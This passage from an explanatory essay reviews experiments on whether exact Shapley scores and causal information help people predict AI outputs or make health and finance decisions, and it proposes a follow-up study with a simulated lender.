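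People made worse predictions with 70% and 55% overlap than with 100%, but they did no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower overlap mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy equally. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

This matters for the technical disputes about Shapley values because developers who replace a roughly correct score with an exact one can't assume that readers will learn more from it. The experiment doesn't show that small improvements are useless, though. Highlighted graphs are also quite different from a list of scores for income and savings, which people already have opinions about. Baer and colleagues chose graphs for that reason, since people in earlier studies with photographs could often solve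 the task just by looking at the picture.

Some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. They had learned to use the highlighting without learning the rule behind it. That could be enough to predict the AI's next answer, but not to explain an answer it has already given, as an auditor must, or to work out what would happen if the graphs changed.

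Participants' own ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. In practice, people usually can't check whether an explanation is correct. A company that asks customers whether an explanation helped could therefore get positive answers even when the explanation is bad.

### Does true causal information help?

True causal information may not help people who read causes into explanations. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, found that it can make decisions worse. They asked roughly 1,700 people what Jane, a new student, should do to avoid gaining weight: go for a half-hour walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends, or watch less television. Some also received a short text or a simple diagram about what affects body weight, based on current health guidance.

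Without extra information, 88.8% chose the healthy diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The share was 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. Most of those misled chose the weekend walk, but the share who told Jane to avoid her friends also rose, from 0.9% to 4.4%.

In further experiments, causal information helped with some questions and hurt with others. One question was about a man with type 2 diabetes going out for hamburgers with his friends, and another was about a man who wants less risk in his retirement savings.

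| Question | Who answered | Correct without information | Correct with causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Everyone | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | Everyone | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes | People without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, repeated | People without diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Retirement savings | Everyone | 70.3% | 58.0% |

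(The last row combines texts and diagrams, and the others are for diagrams.)

People's confidence changed in the same direction as their accuracy. The diagram reduced the share of people who felt very confident from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that causal information helps beginners but confuses people who already have beliefs about a subject, because they struggle to combine the information with those beliefs. People can use a causal diagram when they have no such beliefs. When a diagram showed which switches speed up an imaginary conveyor belt, 92% of participants chose the right ones.

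The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The most direct test compares people with and without diabetes on the same question, but only 23 participants had type 2 diabetes, and their drop in accuracy from 61.5% to 50.0% was not statistically significant. On the retirement question, the diagram seemed to do the most harm to people who said they knew less about finance than others their age. Their accuracy was 80.6% without information and 51.6% with the diagram, while for people who said they knew more it was 66.7% and 62.2%. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant either, but they are the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

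The questions may be part of the reason. The best answer to the diabetes question was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, the only option that combined diet with exercise. A diagram showing both causes makes that answer easy to find. For Jane, several options would change something that affects weight, so people had to judge which would make the biggest difference. Arrows with plus and minus signs don't help with that because they don't show how large each effect is. The bank's applicant would have the same problem if he learned only that income and savings both matter.

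### A replication, and a result that points the other way

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) repeated the weight and retirement questions with 337 new participants and added two about diabetes. Across the four questions, people answered 61.6% correctly without information, 53.5% with a causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. This confirms the basic result, but it is not an independent replication because Samantha Kleinberg worked on both studies.

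Participants also described how they had made their choices, and many had considered factors that the diagrams left out, such as side effects and whether a person could stick to a plan. One preferred exercise to medicine because "we're overmedicating people", and two who both looked for the easiest option disagreed about whether dieting is easy. Some answers counted as wrong may therefore reflect different values or practical judgments rather than a misunderstanding of causes. These differences could explain why accuracy was modest overall, but not why it fell when people received causal information, since the researchers assigned that information at random.

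People who saw a diagram did best if they said they had relied only on the information in it. Among those who read a text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse than others. Kleinberg and colleagues think a partial match may be the hardest case because people have to work out which of their beliefs to keep. They did not check whether the participants' beliefs were true, and they describe the study as exploratory, so this idea is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

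Causal information can also improve decisions about familiar subjects if people aren't given too much of it. *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) tested choices such as buying a house. According to a summary by Kleinberg and colleagues, people decided better when they saw only the part of a causal model relevant to their choice, and worse when they saw extra information. Highlighting the relevant paths in a larger model worked about as well as showing those paths alone.

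This suggests giving the bank's applicant a short statement about his own options, like the conditional advice in the previous section, rather than a diagram of everything that affects his finances. But someone has to decide which part is relevant. The researchers could do this because they wrote the questions, but a bank may not know whether an applicant hopes to earn more, borrow less or contest the decision.

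### A comparison that these experiments leave out

None of these experiments compared the decisions of people given importance scores with those of people given a causal explanation of the outcome. Zheng and colleagues compared causal information with no information, and their participants were not dealing with an AI system. The counsellors saw either SHAP features or no explanation. We therefore don't know whether even a correct causal explanation would help a bank's customers make better choices than a list of scores would.

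Researchers could test this with a simulated lender and equations that specify how applicants' savings respond to their income. Some participants would see SHAP scores for a refused applicant, some a counterfactual explanation, and some causal advice. Each would choose what the applicant should do next, and the simulation would determine whether the lender then approved him and whether he could repay. Another group should receive advice based on a wrong causal graph, because real lenders will sometimes have one, and people may follow confident advice about causes more readily than a list of scores.
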